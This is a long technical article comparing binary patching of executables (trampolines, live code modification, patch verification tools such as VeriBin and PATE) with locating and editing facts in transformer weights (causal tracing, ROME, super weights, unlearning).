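Coverage measures how often a hook could be inserted, not whether the program still works. *A Broad Comparative Evaluation of x86-64 Binary Rewriters* (Schulte, Brown and Folts, 2022) tested ten tools on 3,344 executables. E9Patch produced a new file every time. When it rewrote the programs without trying to change their behaviour, 78 per cent passed a very simple check, such as printing their help text. When it added the instrumentation that a particular testing tool needs, 36 per cent worked with that tool, compared with 70 per cent for the best of the ten.

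Those results are a good reason to test any patched program thoroughly, though they probably understate E9Patch's reliability for repairs, which alter far fewer places. Schulte and colleagues also ran full test suites on unchanged rewrites of three server programs, and E9Patch was the only tool whose output did as well as the originals on all three. They conclude that trampolines are very reliable for adding code but poorly suited to removing or reorganising it.

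### Patching a program while it runs

E9Patch changes the file before the program starts. When a program can't conveniently be stopped, a patcher may want to change its code in memory instead. But one processor may then execute an instruction made of old and new bytes while another is still writing the jump.

A processor can change code in a single step only if the change affects fewer than eight bytes at a suitably aligned address, according to *Runtime Code Modification Explained, Part 3* (2015). Instructions can begin at any address, so many hooks will not qualify. Even a single-step write can go wrong when the jump overwrites several instructions. A thread, one of the sequences of instructions that a program runs in parallel, may have paused after the first of them and will then resume in the middle of the new jump. Hunt and Brubacher left it to the programmer to make sure that no other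 thread was running.

Linux uses a breakpoint to protect the change. A crash report on a Linaro mailing list shows the bytes at each stage as Linux replaces a five-byte call with an instruction that does nothing:

1. e8 47 a6 d5 fe is the original call.
2. cc 47 a6 d5 fe has a breakpoint in the first byte.
3. cc 1f 44 00 00 has the new values in the other four bytes.
4. 0f 1f 44 00 00 is the finished instruction.

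Linux writes a breakpoint over the first byte, then makes all the processors synchronise so that none is still working from the old byte. The other four bytes can then change safely, because any processor that reaches the instruction partway through the change hits the breakpoint, and the handler deals with it.

Intel's official procedure is stricter because it requires the other processors to wait until the change is complete and then run a special instruction before they continue. In a message on the Linux kernel mailing list, a developer recalls that Linux adopted the breakpoint method before Intel fully approved it, after an unofficial hint that it should work (LKML, *x86/alternatives*, 2025). The method is still easy to get wrong. In June 2025, Hiramatsu fixed a failure in how Linux handles these breakpoints (*x86/alternatives*, 2025). Patching the file is much simpler if the program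 can restart.

*MallocSan* (Belkhiri, Dagenais and Lamothe, 2026) combines both approaches to find memory errors in programs without source code. It marks the pointers to heap objects so that the processor faults the first time an instruction uses one. It then hooks that instruction, so that a trampoline checks that each later access stays inside the object. For the hook, MallocSan uses a five-byte jump if there is room, and otherwise a punned jump or a short jump to unused bytes nearby. If none of these is possible, it handles simple instructions inside the fault handler and uses a breakpoint for most of the others. Once a program has several threads, one dedicated thread installs all the hooks.

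Sometimes MallocSan has to hook an instruction that an earlier hook has already displaced. The instruction's old address is now part of another jump, so MallocSan can't write a new jump there. It makes a new copy of all the displaced instructions with the extra check included, then changes one pointer so that the trampoline uses the new copy. A thread still running the old copy can finish safely because that copy stays in memory for a while.

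After a trial run, MallocSan can pass the breakpoints hit most often to E9Patch, which replaces them with jumps in the program file where there is enough room. This cut the running time of a fluid simulation from 45.6 to 23.4 times normal, but that of a transport route planner only from 31.5 to 26.5 times.

### What a hook costs

Those slowdowns are extreme, and E9Patch's own figures also look high. Hooking every jump in the benchmark programs added about 111 per cent to the running time, and hooking every heap write added about 65 per cent. The trampolines in these tests only ran the displaced instruction and returned, so all the added time came from redirecting execution to the trampoline and back. When hooking heap writes, Duck and colleagues measured an overhead of 113 per cent for Chrome and 46 per cent for Firefox.

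A single repair slows a program far less, because the slowdown depends mainly on how often execution reaches a hook. In a molecular modelling program that Belkhiri and colleagues tested, MallocSan checked 271 instructions, which ran about 2,260 times a second in total, and the program took about 2 per cent longer. In a compression program, it checked only 123 instructions, but these ran about 592,000 times a second, and the program took 72 per cent longer.

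Keniston and colleagues give a time of 0.1 microseconds for a jump-based hook, so one that runs a thousand times a second takes up a ten-thousandth of a processor's time. The libarchive repair should take even less time in normal use, since the hooked instruction runs only after the library has freed the memory. The evicted test instruction may add more time, because it now needs two extra jumps every time it runs, even when nothing has gone wrong. A patcher with several neighbours to choose from should therefore avoid evicting one inside a busy loop.

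## What keeps a binary patch local, and how it is checked

Someone who patches an executable usually wants to claim that nothing else changed, and the way processors work makes that claim reasonable. An untouched instruction keeps its meaning, because the processor decodes the same bytes the same way whatever changes elsewhere in the file. An instruction also acts only when execution reaches it. In the libarchive repair, for example, the code that sets start_new_table does nothing on a run that never frees the memory. And an instruction influences later ones only through registers and memory, so a patch can affect other code only if that code reads something the patch wrote.

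A patcher can list a patch's side effects. Zucker, who has spent several years writing small binary patches, says the list should contain the registers the patch reads and writes, the places it may return to, and the registers it may overwrite because no later code needs them. Zucker also warns that recompiling a whole function is more error-prone than changing a few instructions, because the patcher has to understand more of the program.

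In *Abstract, Safe, Timely, and Efficient Binary Modification*, Bernat (2012) defines a modification as safe if, given the same input, the modified program takes the same path through the original code and produces the same output. Anything the added code reads or writes for its own purposes doesn't count as input or output. Bernat wrote this definition for code that only observes a program, such as a counter. A repair has to break the rule on some inputs, so the patcher claims that it holds on all the others.

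### How untouched code can notice a patch

Bernat describes four ways in which a modification can disturb code that nobody meant to change:

- An instruction uses its own address, and the patcher has moved it. A call, for example, saves the address to return to.
- The program reads its own instructions as data, perhaps to calculate a checksum, and finds a jump in place of the original bytes.
- The program tests which parts of memory are unused and comes across a trampoline.
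- A jump leads to an address whose code has moved.

Programs that read their own code or probe memory are often malware trying to detect tampering, but moving instructions can also break ordinary software. In Bernat's tests, the patching toolkit Dyninst 7.0 failed on a benchmark program because the toolkit changed return addresses that the program's error handling relied on.

Bernat leaves out timing, noting that malware writers tend to avoid timing checks because they are hard to get right. Duck and colleagues also assume that a patched program won't react to changes in timing. That is reasonable for a web browser, but an engine controller may have to respond within a fixed time, so a slow patch could cause a fault even if it calculates everything correctly.

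### Why no tool can find every jump

Indirect jumps and calls can hide much more of a program than a single destination. *Macaw* (Scott, Boston and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example. In a stripped Linux program, the start-up code passes the address of the main function to a library routine, which then calls it. The file contains no direct call to main, so a tool that follows only direct calls and jumps will stop before it reaches most of the program. Scott and colleagues solve this by specifying in their tool that the library routine takes a function's address as an argument. They don't treat every number that looks like a code address as one, since some ordinary decimal numbers look the same.

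A disassembler can also mistake data mixed in with code for an x86 instruction. It may then start decoding the next instruction at the wrong byte, and the error can spread, as *Exploiting Control-flow Enforcement Technology for Sound and Precise Static Binary Disassembly* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) points out. Many ARM processors add another difficulty because they have two instruction sets, and which one applies can depend on a value the program calculates as it runs.

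Better tools can reduce these errors but can't eliminate them for all programs. For example, a program might run a long calculation and jump to a certain address if the calculation ever finishes. To determine whether the jump happens, a tool would have to determine whether the calculation finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program, so recovering a program's exact control flow is undecidable in general.

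A tool can still be safe if it assumes too many possible jump destinations, as E9Patch does. Multiverse, an older tool, treats every byte as a possible destination. Zhao and colleagues' tool only lets indirect jumps target endbr64, an instruction that many modern compilers place wherever such a jump may legitimately land. Ignoring other destinations made adding code to programs up to 1.3 times faster, but the method depends on the compiler having inserted those instructions.

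Tools that try to recover a program's exact control flow become less reliable as programs grow. Duck and colleagues estimate that an analysis that is 99 per cent accurate on one program would be about 37 per cent accurate on a program 100 times larger, and close to useless on one 1,000 times larger. Chrome is about 1,200 times the size of ls, a small program that lists files. The estimate appears to come from raising 0.99 to the power of 100, which gives 0.366. This treats the larger program as 100 small ones, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of an error.

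Real errors are unlikely to be so independent. A tool that recognizes the pattern one compiler uses to build jump tables, which are lists of destinations for indirect jumps, will probably get most of that compiler's tables right. The estimate is also for getting an entire program right, but someone who leaves most of the code in place may need accurate control flow for only one function.

### Transplanting a known fix

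*Match & Mend* takes advantage of this by making its most careful analysis only of the functions it will patch. The tool is meant for routers, cameras and other cheap devices whose makers rarely update them. Such devices often contain an old open-source library with a known flaw that the library's developers have since fixed. Installing the new version of the library is risky because the manufacturer may have customised the old one or compiled it with unusual options. The tool instead compiles the fixed library separately and transplants only the repair:

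1. It divides both versions of the faulty function into basic blocks, which are runs of instructions that execution enters only at the start and leaves only at the end.
2. It pairs blocks that contain the same instructions in the same order, ignoring any addresses in them.
3. In the fixed version, it takes everything from the first unpaired block to the last as the patch.
4. It matches references, which are the jumps, calls and uses of data that link one instruction to another. Two references can match if the blocks at either end are a pair.
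5. It copies the patch into added space in the old library and inserts a jump to it. It then redirects the patch's outside references to their counterparts in the old library, and copies over any function or data that has no counterpart.

Redirecting a reference can mean recalculating a stored number. In one example, an instruction at address 100c finds an error message by adding the stored number 13f0 to its own address plus four. The sum is 13f0 + 1010 = 2400, where the message is. In the old library, the instruction moves to 130c and the message is at 2500, so the stored number should become 2500 − 1310 = 11f0. (The paper prints 14f0, which would be correct only if the instruction had stayed at 100c.)

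The tool's developers first tested it on 14 known flaws in four libraries. They compiled each faulty library at three optimisation levels, making 42 cases. They counted a repair as successful if an input known to trigger the flaw no longer did so and the library still passed all the tests it had passed before. The tool succeeded in 32 cases, or 76 per cent. It repaired nine of the flaws at all three levels and two at none.

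Faulty matching caused four of the ten failures. The other six involved two flaws in LibTIFF, an image library, where the tool failed to track data that passed through the stack. A tool can therefore fail to trace a patch's effects even if they are traceable in principle.

The second test used 30 firmware images, the packages of software that run real devices. The tool succeeded in 126 of 131 cases, or 96 per cent. A case counted as a success if the tool could apply the patch and the library then passed its tests. The developers had no inputs that triggered the flaws, so they could not confirm that the patches fixed them. In all five failures, the underlying analysis software could not recover the library's control flow.

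The 96 per cent figure also depends heavily on two libraries, zlib and libflac, which supplied 117 of the cases and had no failures. The tool succeeded in nine of the other 14. Someone with a new flaw to repair should probably expect a success rate closer to 76 per cent, and perhaps less, because the first test included only flaws confined to a single function.

### From comparing bytes to replaying the attack

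Comparing the old and new files byte by byte is the easiest way to check a patch. This catches accidental edits outside the patch but doesn't show what the new instructions do.

Regression tests, which check that a program's existing features still work, are a stronger check because they run the code. For a truck's software, engineers may run the tests in an emulator and then on real hardware. But tests cover only the inputs that someone thought to try. When DARPA (2019) launched its Assured Micropatching programme, it said engineers patched old software by hand, then analysed and tested it manually, with "minimal assurances" that the system would keep working.

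Neither of these checks necessarily shows that the patch fixed the flaw. To test the fix, the patcher can replay the exploit, as 0patch did when its Word file crashed the updated Equation Editor. If the exploit fails, the patch stops that attack, although a slightly different input may still get through. The patcher also needs regression tests, because a program that rejected every input would stop the exploit too.

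### Comparing programs on every input

The strongest check is a proof that the old and new programs agree on every input except those the patch is meant to affect. The proof usually relies on symbolic execution, which runs a program with symbols instead of actual inputs and records the conditions that lead to each path.

*VeriBin* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a function that writes a value at position a in a table of 1,024 entries. The old version rejects any a above 1,023 but accepts negative values, which make it write outside the table. The new version rejects negative values too. Symbolic execution shows that the old function writes when a ≤ 1023 and the new one when 0 ≤ a ≤ 1023. A solver, a program that searches for values meeting a set of conditions or proves that none exist, can then establish that the two functions differ only when a is negative.

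Before comparing two programs, someone has to decide what counts as a difference. *Relational Hoare Logic for Realistically Modelled Machine Code* (2025) explains that the programs' memory can't be identical, because it contains their code, which differs. Temporary values left on the stack after a function returns can also differ harmlessly. *Functionally Equivalent or Not?* (2026) recommends settling what counts as a difference in advance, so that nobody can change the rules after seeing an inconvenient result. No method can decide equivalence for every pair of programs, so the paper also recommends that tools answer "unclear" when necessary.

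To measure how much a patch changes a program's behaviour, Sarker, Satter and Bultan (2026), in *Quantitative Symbolic Patch Impact Analysis*, calculate which inputs make the two versions behave differently and what percentage of all inputs these are. They also found five pairs of C programs that a benchmark wrongly labelled as equivalent, so even people who build such benchmarks can miss differences.

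VeriBin, a tool built by Wu and colleagues, treats a patch as safe only if the new function rejects every input that the old one rejected. For every input the new function accepts, it must also return the same result, write the same values to memory outside the function, and make the same calls. In tests on 86 pairs of executables, VeriBin classified 93 per cent of the patches correctly, with occasional help from a human analyst. It never approved an unsafe patch, but it failed to approve some safe ones.

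VeriBin doesn't check whether a patch fixes the flaw, and some good patches break its rule. Microsoft's first patch for Equation Editor would probably break it, because the patch shortened long font names instead of rejecting them. A patcher should treat a failed check as a reason to examine the patch more closely.

### Assured Micropatching and PATE

DARPA's programme, which Wu and colleagues credit with funding VeriBin, aimed to supply this kind of evidence for old military software. Its test problems came from heavy trucks. Bratus, who ran the programme, describes in *New kinds of tools for maintaining and sustaining software and firmware* (2025) how the problems progressed from small development boards to a Cummins engine controller and then to a networked truck system. The test programs ranged from about a thousand to about five million lines of source code.

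Draper's *How to Deal with Legacy Software Vulnerabilities* presents VIBES, a set of tools that compiles a small source-code patch, inserts it into an executable and uses formal verification to prove that only the intended change was made. Another tool, from Aarno Labs, compares the original and patched versions one function at a time. On one test problem, it reported 20 functions unchanged and one changed, so the engineer had only one function to examine.

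PATE, from the company Galois, splits the original and patched programs into regions that contain no loops, so that each region has a limited number of paths to explore. It works out from the original what each region must preserve, so the user doesn't have to write a specification. It then runs both versions of each region symbolically. Where they can behave differently, PATE produces a formula describing the inputs that cause the difference. For the table function, this formula would amount to a < 0. An engineer can then decide whether the patch was supposed to make that change.

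DARPA reports that the programme produced patches for known flaws in embedded systems, together with proofs that the patches preserved the systems' original functions. It says these proofs cut the time needed to test and deploy a patched system from months to days, but its summary does not name the patched systems or give the proofs' assumptions. Scott and colleagues explain how PATE works without reporting results for any particular program, so it is hard to tell how well it handles large programs.

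PATE also depends on Macaw, the analysis toolkit that Scott and colleagues present, to find a program's code, so PATE's proofs cover only the code that Macaw finds. Scott and colleagues call jump tables a common weak point for Macaw. They have a more accurate way of finding where these jumps can lead, but it is too slow for many uses.

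## Choosing which weights to edit

Someone with a faulty executable can run it on the bad input in a debugger and see which instructions execute. Watching a neural network run reveals much less, because an ordinary transformer uses every layer for every answer. Researchers therefore look for the weights behind a behaviour by interfering with the run and measuring how the answer changes.

### Causal tracing

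The best-known method of this kind is causal tracing, which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. It damages the model's information about the subject of a prompt, then restores one internal state at a time to see which ones bring back the right answer.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) give an example in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* A model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle". Tracing this fact takes four steps:

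1. Run the model normally and save all its activations. Here it gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
2. Run it again, but add random noise to the vectors that represent the subject's tokens. The probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but at one token and one layer, replace the activation with the value saved in step 1. Let the later layers continue from there.
4. Do the same for every other token and layer.

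The tracing effect of a state is the share of the lost probability that comes back when it is restored:

effect = (restored − noisy) / (normal − noisy)

If restoring one state raised the probability of "Seattle" to 0.462, its effect would be 0.461 / 0.922, or one half. The restored state can be the whole running vector or only the update that attention or the feed-forward block adds to it. Restoring a single update usually makes little difference, so researchers tend to restore the updates from several neighbouring layers together.

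Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. Adding noise to the subject's name lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the running vector at layer 15, at the last token of the name, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring the feed-forward updates recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring the attention updates only 1.6. Restoring the vector in the last layers at the end of the prompt also had a strong effect, which is unsurprising because the model is about to answer there.

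Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject as the model processes the end of the subject's name. Attention in later layers then copies the information to the end of the prompt.

However, tracing restores activations, while a patcher has to change weights. Using tracing to choose which weights to edit assumes that if restoring a block's output brings back the answer, the block's matrices store the fact. Meng and colleagues tested this assumption by changing W₂ in one middle layer with a rank-one edit called ROME. The edits worked well, which seemed to confirm that tracing had found the right place.

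### Scoring individual neurons

Tracing needs a separate run for each state it restores. *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2023) gives this as the reason researchers usually trace whole vectors rather than single neurons.

An approach that needs less computation uses gradients, which measure how much a tiny change in one number would change the output. *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021) describes a method that raises a neuron from zero to its actual value in small steps. At each step, it calculates how much a slight further increase would raise the probability of the right answer. The sum over all the steps is the neuron's score, and neurons that score above a threshold count as "knowledge neurons" for that fact. Each one corresponds to a row of W₁ and a column of W₂, which are candidates for editing.

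A high score shows that a neuron affects the answer, but doesn't show that it stores the fact. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) treats the storage claim as an ambitious extension of earlier work, which had found neurons that respond to shallow patterns, such as periods of time ending in "a".

### Hase and colleagues' test

If tracing shows where to edit, a fact that traces strongly to a layer should be easier to change by editing that layer. Hase and colleagues tested this with 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with six billion weights and 28 layers, got right. They used ROME to replace each fact with a false one, trying the edit separately at nine layers. They scored each edit from 0, if the probability of the new answer did not rise, to 1, if the new answer became certain.

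At layer 6, where GPT-J is usually edited, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, so facts that traced strongly to that layer were, if anything, slightly harder to change there. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero.

Hase and colleagues also found that the choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in scores. Adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 per cent.

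The average score was above 96 per cent at every layer except the last, so much of the variation behind those percentages probably came from edits failing at the last layer. That left little for tracing to explain. But success at almost every layer is itself a problem for the idea that tracing finds the right place to edit. The result also held when Hase and colleagues scored paraphrases and related subjects, and when they used another model, another dataset and other editing methods.

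Hase and colleagues then tried to make the editing task more like tracing, in some versions by erasing or strengthening a fact instead of replacing it. Tracing helped most when the task was to make the model answer correctly despite noise in the subject, which is nearly what tracing itself does. Even then, it explained only about 3 per cent more of the variation in editing success, and they acknowledge that this task has little practical use.

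These results refute the assumption that tracing a fact shows which layer to edit, but not the claim that it shows where a model carries information about the fact during a run. Tracing also seems to identify the right token to edit. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied models that fill in missing words anywhere in a text instead of writing only from left to right. Edits worked best at the last token of the subject, where tracing also found the strongest early effect. The best layers for editing overlapped with the traced ones but did not fully match them, so Park and Jo chose layers by testing edits directly.

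An edit can work at the wrong layer because all the layers add to the same running vector. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that other layers contribute. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Meng and colleagues had similarly conjectured that any middle layer could hold any fact equally well. If so, they could not tell from the success of their own edits which of those layers had originally held the fact.

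Tracing may point to different layers for the same fact, depending on how the prompt is worded. In *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, which presents a tool for inspecting edits, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) traced three wordings of the Eiffel Tower's location and got layers 16, 12 and 20. This is only a case study, but a patcher who traced just one of those prompts would not have seen the disagreement.

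### Choosing a layer by trial

A more dependable approach is to edit a sample of facts at each layer and see which layer works best. In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) found that in three models, one well-chosen layer usually did almost as well as the best layer for each fact, so patchers don't need to repeat the search for every fact. The best single layer differed between models but was fairly consistent across datasets.

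Datta and colleagues also propose a shortcut that avoids trial edits. For each layer, it calculates the gradients for the old and new answers, multiplies them entry by entry, and adds up the results. The total is large when both answers depend strongly on the same weights in similar ways. The method picks the layer with the highest total over a sample of facts.

The table compares these choices for GPT-2 XL on a set of biographical texts, using a variant of ROME. The scores measure how accurately the edited models produced the new text.

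| How the layer was chosen | Score |
|---|---|
| Best layer for each fact, after trying them all | 0.890 |
| Best single layer for all the facts | 0.826 |
| Gradient shortcut | 0.748 |
| Causal tracing | 0.689 |

This was one of the hardest cases, and the differences in other cases were often much smaller. On a set of short questions, edits to Llama 2 7B scored 0.958 on average at randomly chosen layers and 0.963 at the layer the shortcut picked. The choice of layer mattered more for generalisation, where scores on paraphrases rose from 0.81 to 0.90. A patcher who tests only the edited prompt could therefore easily choose a poor layer.

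Fine-tuning gives similar results. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (2025) reports near-perfect success on the edited prompts from training almost any part of any layer. Training a whole layer or feed-forward block generalised better, while training only W₁ or W₂ did less damage to the model's other abilities. The paper chooses W₂ in layer 22 for Llama 3 8B but in layer 6 for Qwen2.5 7B, so someone patching a new model should probably not copy the layer number from an old one.

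Trial edits also work for image models. In *Learning Where to Edit Vision Transformers*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2024) used 100 pictures of volleyball that a model had mistaken for basketball. They fine-tuned different groups of three neighbouring layers and found that editing the feed-forward blocks of layers 8 to 10 gave the best balance of generalisation and locality. They then trained a second network to choose which weights in those blocks to change for each picture.

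### Whether the old answer is still there

Hase and colleagues measured how well edits produced a new answer. An edited model may still hold the old answer, which a different question can bring out. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mechanistic Unlearning* that the choice of weights matters much more when a patcher wants to remove the old answer.

Guo and colleagues distinguish between two stages of recall. In the first, feed-forward blocks look up facts about the subject and add them to the vector passed from layer to layer. In the second, later components extract the relevant fact from that vector and turn it into an answer. They think that methods like causal tracing tend to select second-stage components because these affect the output more directly. Editing those components may block one way of expressing a fact while leaving the fact in the vector.

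To find the lookup stage, Guo and colleagues used prompts about athletes and the sports they play. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict an athlete's sport from the activations after each layer. The probes' accuracy rose sharply at certain layers, which were presumably adding that information. The researchers then fine-tuned only the feed-forward blocks in those layers to change the sport the model associated with 16 or 64 athletes. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same number of weights in components chosen by causal tracing, and also fine-tuned whole models.

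They ran three tests that go beyond repeating the edited prompt:

- **Multiple choice.** They asked for the athlete's sport in a format that the edit had not used. Edits to the lookup blocks carried over to this format much better than the others.
- **Relearning.** They retrained the edited model on the original sports of half the athletes, then asked about the other half. This recovered up to 63 per cent of the supposedly forgotten answers after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20 per cent after edits to the lookup blocks.
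- **Probing.** After edits guided by causal tracing, probes could still read almost all the original sports from the early layers. They found the least trace of the original sports after edits to the lookup blocks.

These edits were more robust, and relearning gives the clearest evidence. If retraining the model on half of the original answers helps it recover the other half, the edit probably hid the information rather than removing it. But the relearning result comes from only one task. When Guo and colleagues changed every player of one sport to golf, the methods performed about equally on most measures, and relearning was too easy to be informative. On a broader set of facts, relearning recovered almost nothing whichever weights they edited, although edits to the lookup blocks still did best on multiple-choice questions.

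There is also no independent way to check whether the lookup blocks held the facts. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by deciding in advance where a model will store something. They took 1,200 fictional people and their personal details from an existing dataset, divided them into six groups, and assigned each group a random 5 per cent of most of the model's weights. While the model trained on text about a group, only that group's weights could change. They did this with models of one and seven billion weights, then tried to remove the details of some groups and keep the others.

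Existing methods stopped the models from giving the details but targeted weights very imprecisely, and attacks could bring the details back. When Boglioni and colleagues restricted a simple removal method to the right weights, it erased the details well and resisted those attacks. This is good evidence that editing only the right weights helps when a fact has a definite location. But a patcher would not know that location, and ordinary training doesn't confine facts to weights chosen in advance.

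*Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) argues that causal tracing puts too much weight on the subject and too little on the relation, such as "is the capital of". Its method edits individual neurons and achieves better locality than earlier methods. Better locality helps limit side effects, but it is a different test from relearning and does not show that the old answer is gone.

Nearly all this evidence concerns facts. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) points out that facts are the easiest thing to edit and measure, so the same patterns may not hold for other kinds of behaviour.

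### One weight that can ruin a model

A few weights are so important that changing one of them can wreck the model. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) call these super weights in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*. When they set one super weight in an early layer's W₂ in Llama 7B to zero, average accuracy on a group of standard tests fell from 70 to 35 per cent, and the model produced gibberish. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 5.7 to 1,211. Removing 7,000 other large weights, some larger than the super weight, raised perplexity only to 6.1.

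The super weight multiplies one neuron's already large value and adds the result to one entry of the running vector. That entry becomes enormous and stays enormous through the later layers. When Yu and colleagues removed the weight but restored the enormous value, the model recovered about 42 per cent of the lost accuracy, so the value explains only part of the damage. Without the super weight, models also favour very common words. For example, the top prediction after "Summer is hot. Winter is" changed from "cold" to "the".

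Finding a super weight takes one prompt. The patcher looks for a layer where both the input and the output of W₂ contain an extreme value. The position of the extreme input gives the weight's column, and that of the extreme output gives its row. Yu and colleagues found at most six super weights in any model they examined. It makes sense to locate them before editing an early layer.

Size alone is a poor guide to which weights matter. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) reproduced the collapse in five models using the positions that Yu and colleagues had published. In five other models they picked weights by size, and removing those had no measurable effect.

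They also tested whether the most important weights are the best ones to train. In OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion weights, they trained between 100 and 8,192 of the largest weights and froze the rest. Accuracy on a multiple-choice science test fell from 61 per cent to about 25 per cent, no better than guessing. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights from the same kind of matrix raised accuracy from 61 to 64 per cent. Yu and colleagues list only two super weights for a version of OLMo-1B, so most of the large weights they trained were not super weights. Even so, the experiment shows that important weights are not necessarily good ones to edit.

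In a small independent experiment, a researcher zeroed one of OLMo-1B's super weights, in row 1764 of W₂ in the second layer, and tried to repair the damage without restoring the weight. Removing it raised perplexity from 17.4 to 2,884, and the model began to repeat itself. The researcher then froze the whole model and trained only a set of numbers to add to row 1764, to match the original model's predictions. After 400 training steps on a laptop, perplexity fell to 25.2.

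The 93 per cent recovery is measured in the model's average prediction error, the logarithm of perplexity. The damage raised this error from 2.86 to 7.97 and the repair lowered it to 3.23, removing 4.74 of the added 5.11. Perplexity was still about 45 per cent higher than in the undamaged model.

The repair changed many weights in the row rather than just restoring the missing number, and keeping only the 16 largest changes made the model noticeably worse. The repaired row still adds to the same entry of the running vector, but using a different mixture of neurons. This shows that a patch can restore most of a behaviour without recreating the original mechanism, though one repair to one model doesn't show how often such a repair would work.

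### What a successful edit shows

In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) tested whether changing a model's behavior by editing one part of it shows that the behavior is stored there. Their model had 1,024 attention heads, the parallel units that make up its attention layers. Earlier researchers had used probes to pick out 16 heads that seemed to represent truthfulness. Simple edits to those heads made the model's answers more truthful, while similar edits to random heads often had almost no effect. This looks like strong evidence that the 16 heads had a special role in truthfulness.

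Wang and Veitch then used training to find the best possible edit for each set of heads. With these edits, random heads often worked as well as the chosen ones, and both did about as well as training across all the heads. They also tried 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time and found five that worked equally well, so an edit's success at one head doesn't show that truthfulness is stored only there. The earlier difference between chosen and random heads came from the quality of the edits. A comparison with random locations is therefore convincing only if the patcher has tried equally hard to make the edit work there.

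In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show that changing an activation can produce the expected answer by switching on a normally dormant pathway. They connect this to rank-one edits and suggest that it explains why the success of an edit does not match the results of tracing.

An example from Benz and colleagues fits this explanation. They converted GPT-2 XL's running vector into word predictions after each layer to see when an answer emerged. For Elon Musk's birthplace, the first hint of South Africa appeared at layer 39, and "South" became the top prediction at layer 42. After a ROME edit at layer 17 changed the birthplace to Germany, "Germany" was already the top prediction at layer 24. The edited model gave the intended answer but seems to have reached it differently.

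Binary patches can mislead in the same way. Suppose the program from *Editing binaries* printed its two messages the wrong way round. A patcher could reverse the conditional jump or swap the distances in the instructions that fetch the messages. Both patches would pass every test of what the program prints, so the patcher could not tell from the tests which part had been wrong. The patcher might still work it out by reading the instructions, but this is rarely possible with a matrix of weights.

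A successful weight edit shows that changing those weights can control the behaviour on the prompts tested, but not that they stored the original behaviour or that no other weights would have worked. This may not matter to someone correcting the capital of Kazakhstan, as long as the model now says "Astana" and its other answers stay the same. It matters a great deal if the aim is to remove a private telephone number, because the number may still be in the file, and anyone who downloads the weights can try to recover it with further training.

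## Writing a new fact into a weight matrix

After choosing a layer, the patcher has to write the new fact into a matrix of millions of numbers. ROME, the rank-one edit that Meng and colleagues used to test causal tracing, calculates the change with a short formula. *Knowledge in Superposition* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) describes that formula as the foundation of the leading methods for editing facts. The formula depends on treating the matrix as a store.

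### Keys and values

In editing, the list of neuron values that enters W₂ is the key, and the update that W₂ returns is the value. If W is the matrix, k the key for "Kazakhstan" and v its value, then Wk = v.

One matrix can hold many such pairs. Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, explain this with keys that all have length one and lie at right angles to each other. Write each value as a column, multiply it by its key written as a row, and add up the products:

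W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + …

The raised T turns a column into a row. Multiplying W by k₁ returns exactly v₁, because k₁ᵀk₁ is 1 and the product of k₁ with every other key is 0. Storing another pair only requires adding another product vkᵀ to W.

This stops working when there are too many keys for all of them to be at right angles to each other. In GPT-2 XL a key has 6,400 numbers, so the limit is 6,400 keys. A matrix can store more pairs than that, but the values it returns will generally be slightly wrong, and the best matrix is the one that minimizes the total squared error.

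Bau and colleagues used this idea to edit programs that generate pictures. By changing one stored pair, they made a model draw hats on horses. Another edit produced trees growing out of towers. ROME applies the same mathematics to facts.

The earlier paper *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) treats each neuron as a separate memory, with a row of W₁ as its key and a column of W₂ as its value. ROME instead treats the activations of all the neurons together as one key, so its edits can change the whole of W₂.

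### Finding the key and the value

To find the key for "Kazakhstan", the patcher runs the model on the name and records the neuron values at the name's last token. These values vary with the preceding words, so ROME runs the name after each of 20 short pieces of random text and averages the results.

The new value is harder to find because nobody knows in advance which vector will lead the model to "Astana". ROME replaces the block's output at the last token of "Kazakhstan" with a trial vector z and lets the later layers continue from there. It then adjusts z in up to 20 small steps, using gradients as in training but leaving every weight alone. The steps reduce this quantity:

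−log(probability of "Astana" after the prompt) + penalty

The first term falls as "Astana" becomes more likely. The penalty rises as the model's predictions after "Kazakhstan is a" move away from the original ones. This discourages a vector that stops the model from identifying Kazakhstan as a country. The final z becomes the new value, v.

The penalty doesn't always work. When Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to attribute the video game Sonic Drift 2 to Microsoft, the model wrote that Microsoft had used the game for years as a standard for Microsoft Office.

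### Deriving the update

The patcher now has a key k and a new value v, and needs an edited matrix Ŵ for which Ŵk = v. Many matrices satisfy this equation. ROME uses the one that least changes the values for a large sample of ordinary keys.

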